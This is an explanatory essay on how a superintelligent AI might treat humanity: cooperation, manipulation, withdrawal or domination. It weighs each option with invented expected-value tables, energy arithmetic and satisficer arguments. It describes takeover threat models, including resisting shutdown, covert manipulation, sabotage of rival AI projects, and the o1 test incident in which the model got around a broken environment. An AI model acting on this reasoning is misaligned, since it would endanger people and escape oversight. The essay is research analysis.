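# Would a superintelligent AI cooperate with humanity, manipulate it, or leave it alone?

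## The options open to a superintelligent system

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has observed one, but philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued for about two decades over how such a system would treat people if it had goals of its own. Some expect it to trade with humanity or quietly manipulate people, others expect it to go elsewhere, and still others expect it to take control by force.

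In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that would far surpass the most gifted people in almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A system with such social skills could achieve a good deal just by talking. But an AI might not need all these abilities to be dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) points out that superhuman ability in one crucial area, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, might be enough.

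Some early depictions of machines that simply leave come from fiction. In *Golem XIV*, a book by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that appeared in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, the Pentagon's war computer becomes more intelligent than its builders and loses interest in military matters, which it finds illogical. It lectures humans on their place in evolution and then falls silent, and nobody learns why. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a group of conversational operating systems undergo an upgrade that frees them from needing matter to run on. They later depart for somewhere that one of them cannot explain to the man who loves her. The upgrade removes the main difficulty with leaving, which is that a machine that needs matter and energy needs things people also use. In a 2015 post on the blog World of Weird Things, the writer imagined an AI going about its business with little attention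 to humans, but conceded that it would need space and energy that people control and might not give up.

### Why an indifferent system would still affect people

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what people want. The misaligned AI described in this literature is usually indifferent to people rather than hostile. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence is no reason to expect benevolence.

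Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk the same year, he illustrated them with a robot built to play chess. The robot values only chess and can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and its goal includes no concern for anyone it might hurt in the process. Bostrom gave the idea its present name and extended it to goals that look modest. A system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recheck that it had made 32.

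The claim has limits that underlie much of the later disagreement. It covers most possible goals, not all of them, and it concerns the best available strategy, not just a useful one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, illustrates the second limit with air fares: a $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but nobody buys it when a $400 ticket does the same. So showing that almost any AI would want resources doesn't show that it would seize them from people, since it might have a better way to get them. The article argues that trade fails the same test: a paperclip-making AI that gains something by respecting property rights would still ignore them if unrestrained expansion produced more paperclips. Bostrom acknowledges that the reasoning becomes much less clear for an AI unsure whether it has powerful rivals.

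An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it is powerful enough to completely dominate all opponents. Sotala adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to endanger human society on a global scale (he sets the threshold at ten million deaths). An AI could gain a major strategic advantage without ever gaining a decisive one.

### Four courses of action

Cooperation means that the AI and people each provide something the other wants, on terms that people would accept if they understood them. The AI might work for pay, trade, or obey laws in return for being left running. An indifferent AI would do this only if it benefited, which depends largely on human leverage, meaning what people can withhold from the AI and the losses they can impose on it. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the AI cooperates when humanity can credibly impose sanctions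 for misbehaviour. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that present methods will produce cooperative systems. Developers mostly train systems to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, but people and institutions change their behaviour once a system is deployed, so what it learned no longer fits. This is a concern about competence as well as motive, because an AI could stand to gain from cooperation and still be bad at it.

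Manipulation means getting people to do what the AI wants by influencing them in ways they would reject if they understood them. People keep their positions and still formally approve decisions. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a strategy AI that has served a technology company well advises it to gain power in increasingly questionable ways, and the company follows the advice. Meanwhile, code written by the same AI secretly sabotages competing AI projects.

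An AI that chose withdrawal would leave alone both people and the resources they live on, either by staying apart on Earth or by going elsewhere. An AI that ignored people but covered their farmland with solar panels would therefore not have withdrawn. Defenders of this option often appeal to the abundance of space.

Domination means taking control from people against their will. It includes both human extinction and a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing.

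An AI could easily combine these options. It could trade honestly with one government while deceiving another, or cooperate with people until it had built the rockets it needed to leave. Manipulation can also be a means of domination. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that people controlling a very capable AI could use it to take power covertly, or to manipulate populations into willingly accepting them as leaders, and an AI acting on its own account could use the same methods. Researchers worry most about a sequence that starts with cooperation. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine behaves well while doing so yields more decimals, then changes its conduct as soon as it expects destroying humanity to yield more. But a takeover may involve no sudden change. Sotala also describes a gradual one, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another because each handover makes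 financial sense, until AI systems make all the decisions.

### How a goal-directed system would compare them

A system that chooses among these options needs some way of ranking them. The standard assumption is that it picks the one with the highest expected value:

expected value = (chance of success × value if it succeeds) + (chance of failure × value if it fails) − cost

Omohundro argues that an AI would reason this way because anything else leaves it open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel and time without ending up better off. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, and Bostrom had already noted a weakness in it, which is that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it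 doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. The formula is therefore best read as an idealisation that a very capable system might approach without matching.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in a 2025 essay that an AI system must meet several conditions before it would have reason to seek power. It has to make plans and carry them out, consider seizing power as one of its options, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. A system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has little use for a plan that takes a year.

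In this example, which uses invented numbers, complete control over everything on Earth is worth 100 to the AI and being shut down is worth 0. Failed cooperation is worth 10, because people restrict the AI but leave it running. Each entry in the last three columns gives the chance of success and then the expected value.

| Option | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Cost | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
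|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 40 | 10 | 5 | 90%: 32 | 90%: 32 | 90%: 32 |
| Manipulation | 70 | 0 | 5 | 20%: 9 | 70%: 44 | 95%: 61.5 |
| Withdrawal | 60 | 0 | 20 | 5%: −17 | 40%: 4 | 95%: 37 |
| Domination | 100 | 0 | 30 | 1%: −29 | 40%: 10 | 98%: 68 |

For the very strong AI, domination has an expected value of 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 − 30 = 68. The weak AI does best by cooperating, the stronger one by manipulating and the very strong one by dominating. Their best options differ only because their chances of success differ, since the goals, and the values and deductions for each option, are the same in all three cases.

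The table makes at least one important simplification by treating each stage as a separate choice. An AI that expects to grow would compare whole plans, and a weak AI that failed to seize power would also lose the 68 it could have had later, which gives it a reason to wait. But rivals give it a reason to hurry. Sotala observes that if two AI systems could each take over given enough time, each has to fear that the other will move first, and either might strike early at poor odds because it expects its odds to get worse.

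Carlsmith's framework has much the same parts as the formula. He illustrates it with an employee who is thinking about hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live on the run under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing to get it, how much she fears being caught, and how content she is with her job. Most of these considerations stop mattering for an AI that can take over very easily and by many different routes. Failure is too unlikely to matter, and if the AI has scruples about one route, it can choose another. Its decision then depends only on whether it prefers ruling the world, even slightly, to the best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a first superintelligence would be in this position if AI progress were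 very rapid, but far from certain, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already be at work, some of them guarding against it.

### What "not worth the cost" has to mean

The claim that domination would not be worth the cost combines three others: that the AI would gain little from it, that the cost would be high, and that the alternative is good. In the table, a modest change to the first or second is enough to stop domination from being the best option. If complete control is worth 90 to the very strong AI instead of 100, the expected value of domination falls to 58.2. If the cost is 40 instead of 30, it falls to 58. Both figures are below the 61.5 for manipulation, so the AI would choose manipulation, and people would still not be in charge. For cooperation to be the best choice, someone has to make it better for the AI. If a successful deal is worth 90 to the AI instead of 40,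 cooperation has an expected value of 77, the highest of any option.

Critics dispute each of the three claims. Whether the gain is small depends on whether the AI's goals are satiable, meaning that it can fully meet them, as a diver can have enough oxygen. An insatiable goal always benefits from more resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, argue that one insatiable goal among many satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable. They make this argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book.

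People also disagree about whether an AI would do better by taking over violently or by staying peaceful. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's 2024 version of his essay, Matthew Barnett argues that violent takeover would have greater drawbacks for an AI than gaining power lawfully and peacefully. Another commenter there guesses that an AI whose values have almost nothing in common with ours would value its best peaceful option at very close to zero. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI that leaves people free would keep facing the risk of a competitor.

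People can influence some of these quantities. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how the expected value of cooperating compares with that of fighting, given the risk of defeat. An AI that is unsure of winning has less reason to fight. He suggested building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

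Nobody can fill in the table with measured values, and the evidence is indirect. Much of it consists of arguments, which are only as good as their premises. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about costs, power and goals. Historical cases of unequal power involved real stakes, but all the parties were humans or animals, with bodies and needs in common. Other evidence comes from experiments on how far AI systems can change people's minds, and from tests and incidents in which current systems' aims conflicted with those of their users or developers. This evidence concerns actual AI systems, but ones that people can still switch off. Good behaviour from these systems is hard to interpret, because in the first column of the table cooperation is also the best choice for an AI that will dominate people in the third column.

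## The argument that the universe is big enough for AI to leave Earth alone

Nearly all the matter and energy an AI could ever use lies beyond Earth, and a machine doesn't need air or food, so it would seem to have little reason to fight people for the one planet they can live on. Whether an AI would withdraw depends partly on physics and astronomy, so readers can check some of the claims about it with simple arithmetic.

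### The case for leaving

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, sees no cause for violence between humans and AI systems because they would live in different places. Humans can survive only in a thin layer of oxygen around a small planet, while AI systems could live almost anywhere. He predicts that AI systems will leave Earth for good, much as most humans left the East African Rift Valley, where the species began. The comparison doesn't quite support him, since millions of people still live in the valley. Tipler also expects AI systems to be peaceful from the start, because he thinks science depends on a free and non-violent exchange of ideas, but an indifferent AI might not be peaceful.

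Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur, made a more practical case in a 2015 blog post, *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*. Species fight mostly over resources that both need, and he thinks a superintelligence would need different ones from ours. Polar cold would help to cool its computers, a vacuum is useful for making electronics, and solar panels work best in strong, constant sunlight. Cooling is harder in space than it sounds, however, because a machine in a vacuum can shed heat only by radiating it. A superintelligence that never dies could also spend several centuries travelling to another star. World of Weird Things, which criticised the post, compared humanity's position to that of bees near a building site. People building a launch pad have nothing against bees, but might destroy a hive or two. The number of hives destroyed would depend on how much people wanted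 to build.

An AI could also live elsewhere and still need things from Earth. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people dig pit mines and launch satellites even though they don't live deep underground or in orbit.

*Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, a 2023 piece by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that killing everyone would be hard, so a superintelligence would need a good reason to try. Attacking people would make them more of a threat to it, which undercuts the usual reason given, self-defence. It would also gain little, since most resources lie beyond Earth and it could wait to reach them. Gans adds that a superintelligence may not yet know what it will need from Earth, which gives it a reason not to damage the planet. But an AI that wants to keep its options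 open on Earth also has a reason to keep some control over it, and Gans accepts that it might use "other control mechanisms" that people probably wouldn't notice. That would be manipulation, even if people believed the AI had left them alone.

The abundance of space and the difficulty of fighting people also tend to matter at different times. A new AI that depended on human power stations would lose a lot in a war, but it couldn't mine asteroids either. By the time it could build an industry in space, it might be able to defeat people with few losses. Both considerations favour leaving only if there is a period when the AI can manage without Earth but can't easily take it.

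Gans also asks why nobody has seen any alien superintelligences, if such machines tend to destroy their makers and then spread. Their absence is an equal problem for Tipler's argument, because the peaceful machines he describes would spread just as far.

### What it would cost to spare Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky replied to the abundance argument in a 2024 essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded). He imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures its whole output. Earth would go dark unless the AI left a hole for it. The cost of the hole is the share of sunlight that would otherwise reach Earth. To calculate it, divide the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun by the area of the whole sphere over which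 sunlight has spread by the time it gets this far:

share of sunlight = πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d²

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. This follows from Earth's radius R of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and its distance d from the Sun of 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. An AI that left the hole open would likewise have slightly less energy, and an indifferent AI would get nothing in return. Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either, since the AI could probably produce more with it than they could.

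He uses the comparison only against the inference that people are safe because the solar system is large, and he says explicitly that it isn't meant to show that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but his wealth doesn't make him want one. For the same reason, the comparison can't show that an AI would have no wish to spare people. If it had even a faint wish to, how little this would take would count heavily in their favour. Such an AI wouldn't need a large solar system to act on that wish, either. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

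The figure of $77 also assumes a rather elaborate piece of engineering. Earth moves, so the hole has to move with it, and each collector would have to turn aside as it crossed the line between Earth and the Sun. A simpler design would leave a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. At Earth's distance this gap is a band 2R wide and 2πd long, and its share of the sphere is:

(2R × 2πd) ÷ 4πd² = R ÷ d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

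That is about 94,000 times as much sunlight as the moving hole would let through. This figure treats the Sun as a single point of light, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a fixed gap in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to be much wider to leave the Sun's whole face visible from Earth.

| Gap in the shell | Share of the Sun's output let through | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
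| Hole that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Fixed band along Earth's orbit, Sun treated as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Fixed band in a shell at Mercury's distance, whole Sun visible | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

More collectors farther out could recover most of the light in the last row, because very little of it would be heading for Earth. The corrections strengthen Yudkowsky's case against relying on abundance alone, since an indifferent AI would be giving up more than he calculated. They also weaken the hope that a very slight concern for people would be enough, although even the most wasteful design loses less than 1% of the Sun's output.

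### Biomass and rivals

In his 2023 post, Soares gives reasons why an indifferent AI wouldn't stay away from Earth even before it had a Dyson shell. One is that the biosphere contains a lot of energy. He recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't done the calculation for years.

His memory was about right. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) estimates that the world's living things store 19.2 × 10²¹ joules of chemical energy, most of it in land plants, especially forests. Spread over 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, that is about 1.3 × 10⁸ joules per square metre. Sunlight at the ground averages roughly 180 watts per square metre over day and night, or 1.6 × 10⁷ joules a day. The biomass therefore holds about eight days' worth of sunlight.

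An AI could collect this energy only once, though. Plants store about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year, so they would take about a decade to replace what the AI had burned, even if nothing ate the new growth. Solar panels on the same land would supply more energy than the fire within weeks, even allowing for losses in both. In about 50 microseconds, the Sun gives off as much energy as the whole biosphere contains, so burning the biosphere would add very little to the supply of an AI with a Dyson shell.

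The biosphere is worth more to an AI that is still on Earth and in a hurry. The energy in the biosphere would have met all human energy demand at the 2013 rate for about 36 years. Soares explains that an insatiable AI might be in a hurry because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are continually passing out of reach, so an AI that starts sooner can reach more of them.

His more general point is that an AI doesn't have to choose between the biosphere and the Sun, because it can use both. This holds even if the biosphere isn't a rich source, as long as the AI would get more energy out of it than it spent on collecting it. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with chimpanzees. People already have plenty of land, but they still clear chimpanzee habitat because they can have that land too.

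While an AI's machines are scarce, it has good reason to send them to the richest sites first, which may not include Earth. That reason weakens once the machines can build copies of themselves, and Earth has the advantage that the first machines are already here.

Soares's argument about a rival superintelligence is stronger than his argument about energy. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that people will build a rival that takes 1% of the Sun's output from it. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of the Sun's output. These numbers are invented, but the loss is more than 200,000 times the sunlight the AI would give up through the moving hole, so even a small risk of competition could easily matter more to it than Earth's sunlight. Soares thinks taking humanity apart would probably be easier than securing everything the AI builds against whatever people built next.

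How much a rival could take depends on the first AI's head start. If both AIs' industries double every year, the industry of a rival that starts five years later will remain 1/32 the size of the first AI's. An AI that already controlled most of the solar system might face little threat from anything people could build on one planet, but one that left early, with a small probe and no industry, would face a serious threat because its rival would start with Earth's factories.

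The AI could prevent a rival without killing anyone, by leaving a system behind to watch data centres or by stopping people from making advanced chips. It would then dominate people, but they would survive. The rival-AI argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the AI would withdraw completely, but a much weaker reason to expect extinction.

### Leaving at once or building on Earth first

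An AI could leave early, carrying just enough equipment to start an industry elsewhere, or late, after using Earth to make that equipment. An early departure would do little damage and might take only a few rocket launches, which people already sell. But the AI would need a compact set of machines that could mine an asteroid, refine the metals and make new computer chips without help from Earth. Nobody has built such a set, and developing it might take a large industry. An AI in a hurry would also grow faster from a planet full of factories than from one small payload.

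This is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble even from an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied. It might want only a few solar systems and have no hostility toward anyone, but it would start on Earth, and they think the most direct way to get those solar systems is to extract Earth's resources until the planet is uninhabitable.

Waste heat from an AI's industry on Earth could be enough to harm people. Earth has to radiate away all the energy that industry releases on it, and its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates. Schramski and colleagues cite figures that put people's average rate of energy use in 2013 at 16.8 terawatts. An industry that used 70 times as much, from fission or fusion reactors, would add about 1% to the solar energy Earth absorbs and warm the planet by about 0.7°C. One that used 700 times as much would add about 10% and warm it by around 7°C.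 If energy use doubled every year from the 2013 rate, it would reach 70 times that rate in about six years and 700 times a little over three years later.

The same limit gives a growing industry a reason to move into space, where it can keep adding radiators. In the long run, then, physics supports Tipler and Svedic's expectation that machines will prefer other places. But Earth might become unliveable for people before the move is complete.

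Solar power would avoid much of the heating but would need space. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that wild plants, crops, ocean plankton and solar panels together capture only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface. But a collector shades whatever lies beneath it, so an AI that covered the fields to catch the other 99.5% would also take the crops' light. It could keep to deserts, as Svedic suggested, but an indifferent AI would do so only as long as deserts took the fewest resources to build on.

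Human industry is a partial precedent. Schramski and colleagues estimate that people have reduced the living biomass on Earth by about 45% over the past 2,000 years and altered some 83% of the ice-free land. Most did this because they wanted timber or land for crops and grazing, and few had anything against forests.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes what a much larger expansion could involve, including boiling oceans and an AI taking the biosphere apart for its energy and materials. He thinks that if misaligned AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product. But he also thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI with any reason to accept that delay could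 keep people alive without preserving the planet. It would give up less by keeping them in a shelter while destroying the environment outside, and less still by scanning their brains and running them as software. Only preserving Earth, which would require the AI to give up the most, resembles what Tipler and Svedic had in mind.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, doubts that people would die this way, because they would fight back if factories were destroying their habitat. He argues that humanity could die purely by accident only if an AI had first disempowered everyone almost instantly, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His objection makes accidental death less likely, but it doesn't support the argument that an AI would leave people alone, because an AI that builds on Earth first would have to win their consent or overcome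 their resistance.

### An AI that wants little

All these dangers come from an AI that wants a lot of resources, or wants them soon. An AI content with a few gigawatts wouldn't need a Dyson shell and could run in a desert for centuries without inconveniencing anyone. There are two arguments that such an AI wouldn't protect people for long. One is that developers would replace it, and the other is that it might build a more ambitious AI itself.

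To make the first argument, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another, and if OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue. The unambitious AI would not protect people from its successors. If each new superintelligence had an independent 5% chance of being ambitious and able to act on it, the chance of at least one such AI among 50 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Yudkowsky thinks only an international treaty against building superintelligence would stop companies from building more.

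He and Soares also argue that commercial pressure favours ambition. *Can we just make it lazy?* says that customers don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests. Another page of the supplement, *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, adds that hard problems such as developing medical cures call for initiative, so companies will train for it. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI essay is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. During a hacking test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test equipment. The model found a control system that someone had left open and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret it was looking for.

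The example shows persistence, which isn't the same as wanting a lot. The model worked hard to get one secret, and nothing in the episode suggests that it wanted anything afterwards. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, defends every pawn but doesn't plan for anything outside the game. Companies have obvious reasons to build systems that persist until they finish a task and to avoid ones that then start projects of their own. They would also train systems not to leave. So the replacement argument shows convincingly that developers would keep building AIs after one left, but it doesn't establish that a later one would want the solar system. The 5% in the example may also be too high for later systems if developers learn from the earlier ones, or too low if competition makes them careless.

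Yudkowsky's partial answer is that modest behaviour is weak evidence of modest wishes. A friend who seems to have no ambitions has never been credibly offered the universe, and neither has any AI system so far.

The second argument concerns satisficing. A maximiser looks for the best available outcome, while a satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If it values paperclips and its level is nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. He then compares a world containing an agent that maximises some utility U with a world containing one that only satisfices it:

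expected U with a maximiser ≥ expected U with a satisficer

The maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as the satisficer. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code may therefore find it easier to reach nine paperclips by becoming a maximiser than by working out its own plan.

A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants at least nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down. Sally knows she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expected total is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9. Before the toss, Sally can therefore raise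 her expected total to nine only by turning herself into a maximiser.

Other commenters raised objections, some of them strong. Armstrong's inequality shows that a maximiser would do at least as well, but a satisficer doesn't care about doing better than its target level, so if it can reach that level as it is, it has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it has no reason to stay as it is either. Both options are good enough, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which his definition leaves open. The change therefore isn't inevitable, but nobody should count on it not happening.

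Another commenter thought that Armstrong had set the limit in the wrong place. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. A more natural satisficer would give no value to any paperclip after the ninth, so it would reject that gamble and make nine. But this agent still maximises expected value, with the value capped at nine paperclips. It has the same weakness that Bostrom found in his machine with 32 paperclips, because it can always become slightly more certain that it has reached the cap.

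Armstrong allowed an exception for cases in which others penalise an agent for being a maximiser, as people might well do. One commenter observed that an attempt to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, so a satisficer could do better by asking for something modest that people were likely to grant. But its restraint would then weaken as people lost the power to stop it.

A satisficer could also remain one but build a maximiser to work for it. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant and never work again. The servant might keep gathering resources long after its maker was satisfied. Gans's essay contains a good reply, although he was writing about AI systems that improve themselves. Any AI that builds a more capable one has to make sure that its creation doesn't become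 a competitor, which is the same problem people face now. A satisficer that needs only a few gigawatts has little to gain from a servant that might take them away. Unless it knew how to align the servant with its own goals, doing the work itself could easily be safer.

Designers might try to rule out the servant in advance. *Lazy AI*, a proposal on LessWrong, would reward a system for completing a task to an acceptable standard and then staying dormant until someone gave it another instruction. Whether this worked would depend on what the system learned to value. If it came to value dormancy for its own sake, it would have a reason to make sure that nobody disturbed it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such training to produce a surface habit, and they doubt it would survive in an AI clever enough to cure cancer. They think a mind that simply pursues its goals has a simpler structure than one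 that pursues them with limited effort and also avoids building anything that would pursue them harder. They base this on their reading of past research and cite no experiment. Until someone can test whether restraint lasts as a system becomes more capable, both their view and the hope that an unambitious AI would stay unambitious remain predictions.

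## Reasons to spare people that do not depend on human power

An AI that had already taken control would need nothing from people and have little to fear from them, but it could still have reasons to spare them. It might care about them slightly, want to study them, or worry about how some stronger being would judge its conduct.

### Slight concern

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend), responded to Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us* in the comments. He argued that a very small preference for human survival could be enough for an AI to spare people, because doing so would take so few of its resources. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck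 the human habitat, and keeping Earth liveable would slow it by closer to a month than a year.

Astronomy supports his range. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. An AI that delayed for a month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion. Expanding alien civilisations would add to the loss by claiming some territory first. Matolcsi puts that loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year, or about one part in 1.2 billion a month.

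Yudkowsky used Arnault and the $77 to argue that someone won't necessarily want to give money away just because it would cost them little. Christiano replies that people often do want to give a little. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts that advanced AI systems will have preferences so simple and coherent that none concerns the civilisation that built them. But when so little is at stake for the AI, a faint dislike of people could also decide the matter.

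Christiano still thought an AI takeover would be reasonably likely to kill billions of people, though he put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He expected most of the danger to come from causes other than indifference. AI systems at war with each other might need to grab resources within days, and a weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a data centre.

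Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thinks that giving an AI even a little concern that would survive as it became more capable and reflected on its values is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. The hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and a developer who could do that could presumably also make it care a lot. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build in a little kindness as a fallback. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, who thinks slight concern could arise by accident. Evolution had no goal of making humans care about other species, yet many of them do, at least a little. But humans are only one example, and nobody knows how typical they are.

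The two also disagreed about what a slightly caring AI would do. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them. He compared the AI to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes made a similar point about pets, that a plush toy partly satisfies the wish for one and is much cheaper to keep. In another exchange with Soares, Christiano responded that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. Soares was partly persuaded, and thought it more likely than before that an AI would keep existing people but warp them in some direction it preferred.

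Another reader of Soares's post suggested a concern that avoids this problem. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. It would have no desire for humans to exist and would never create any, but it would respect those already here, as it would respect intelligent octopuses. An imitation couldn't satisfy this motive, because it concerns how the AI treats existing people.

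### How slight is too slight

An AI with a slight preference for people's survival would reliably protect them if it devoted a fixed share of its resources to them, however rich it became. If it instead attached a fixed value to their survival, it would give them up whenever something else was worth more. One of Greenblatt's readers illustrated this second kind of preference by pointing out that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

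Another reader of Greenblatt's notes gave numbers that show how much this matters. Suppose an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would cost it eight billion units, as much as it would gain from eight million stars. The reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But if a typical galaxy has 100 billion stars, then by Ord's figure a year's delay costs 300 billion of them:

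longest acceptable delay = 8 million ÷ 300 billion per year ≈ 14 minutes

This AI would leave the solar system unused if that were the only way to keep people alive, but it would let them all die if saving them meant waiting 15 minutes.

Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind of concern, which he considers natural. Even people with fairly utilitarian views, who try to bring about the greatest total good, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepted that an AI that valued only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to treat people differently from any other matter. Whether an AI would spare people therefore depends largely on whether its goals include rules about how to act as well as results to bring about, and nobody can yet say whether a superintelligence's goals would include such rules.

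Greenblatt also lists cases in which even the first kind would fail. An AI might be impatient. If it valued next year at 95% of this year (a discount factor of 0.95), it would lose about 0.4% of the value of its plans by waiting a month, more than 200 million times what a patient AI would lose. But an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover that took years, and would be readier to accept a deal. An AI with rivals could lose much of what it stood to gain if it paused for people and they did not. Or an AI might never get round to sparing people. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some attention.

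An AI that spared people would also have to stop them from building a rival AI, which Soares thought would be harder than killing them. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the person needs to live. This is surely right for an AI with the resources of a solar system, but it may not be true of an AI in its first months, when it would need those guards for other work.

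### Curiosity and option value

An AI with no concern for people might still find them interesting. In 2023 the economist James Miller and several co-authors published *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter that tries to persuade a future AI to preserve humanity. One of their arguments is about option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. The AI may later discover a use for people, and recreating them could cost more than keeping them would have done. The reasoning fits in one line:

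keep people if (chance of needing them later × cost of recreating them) > cost of keeping them

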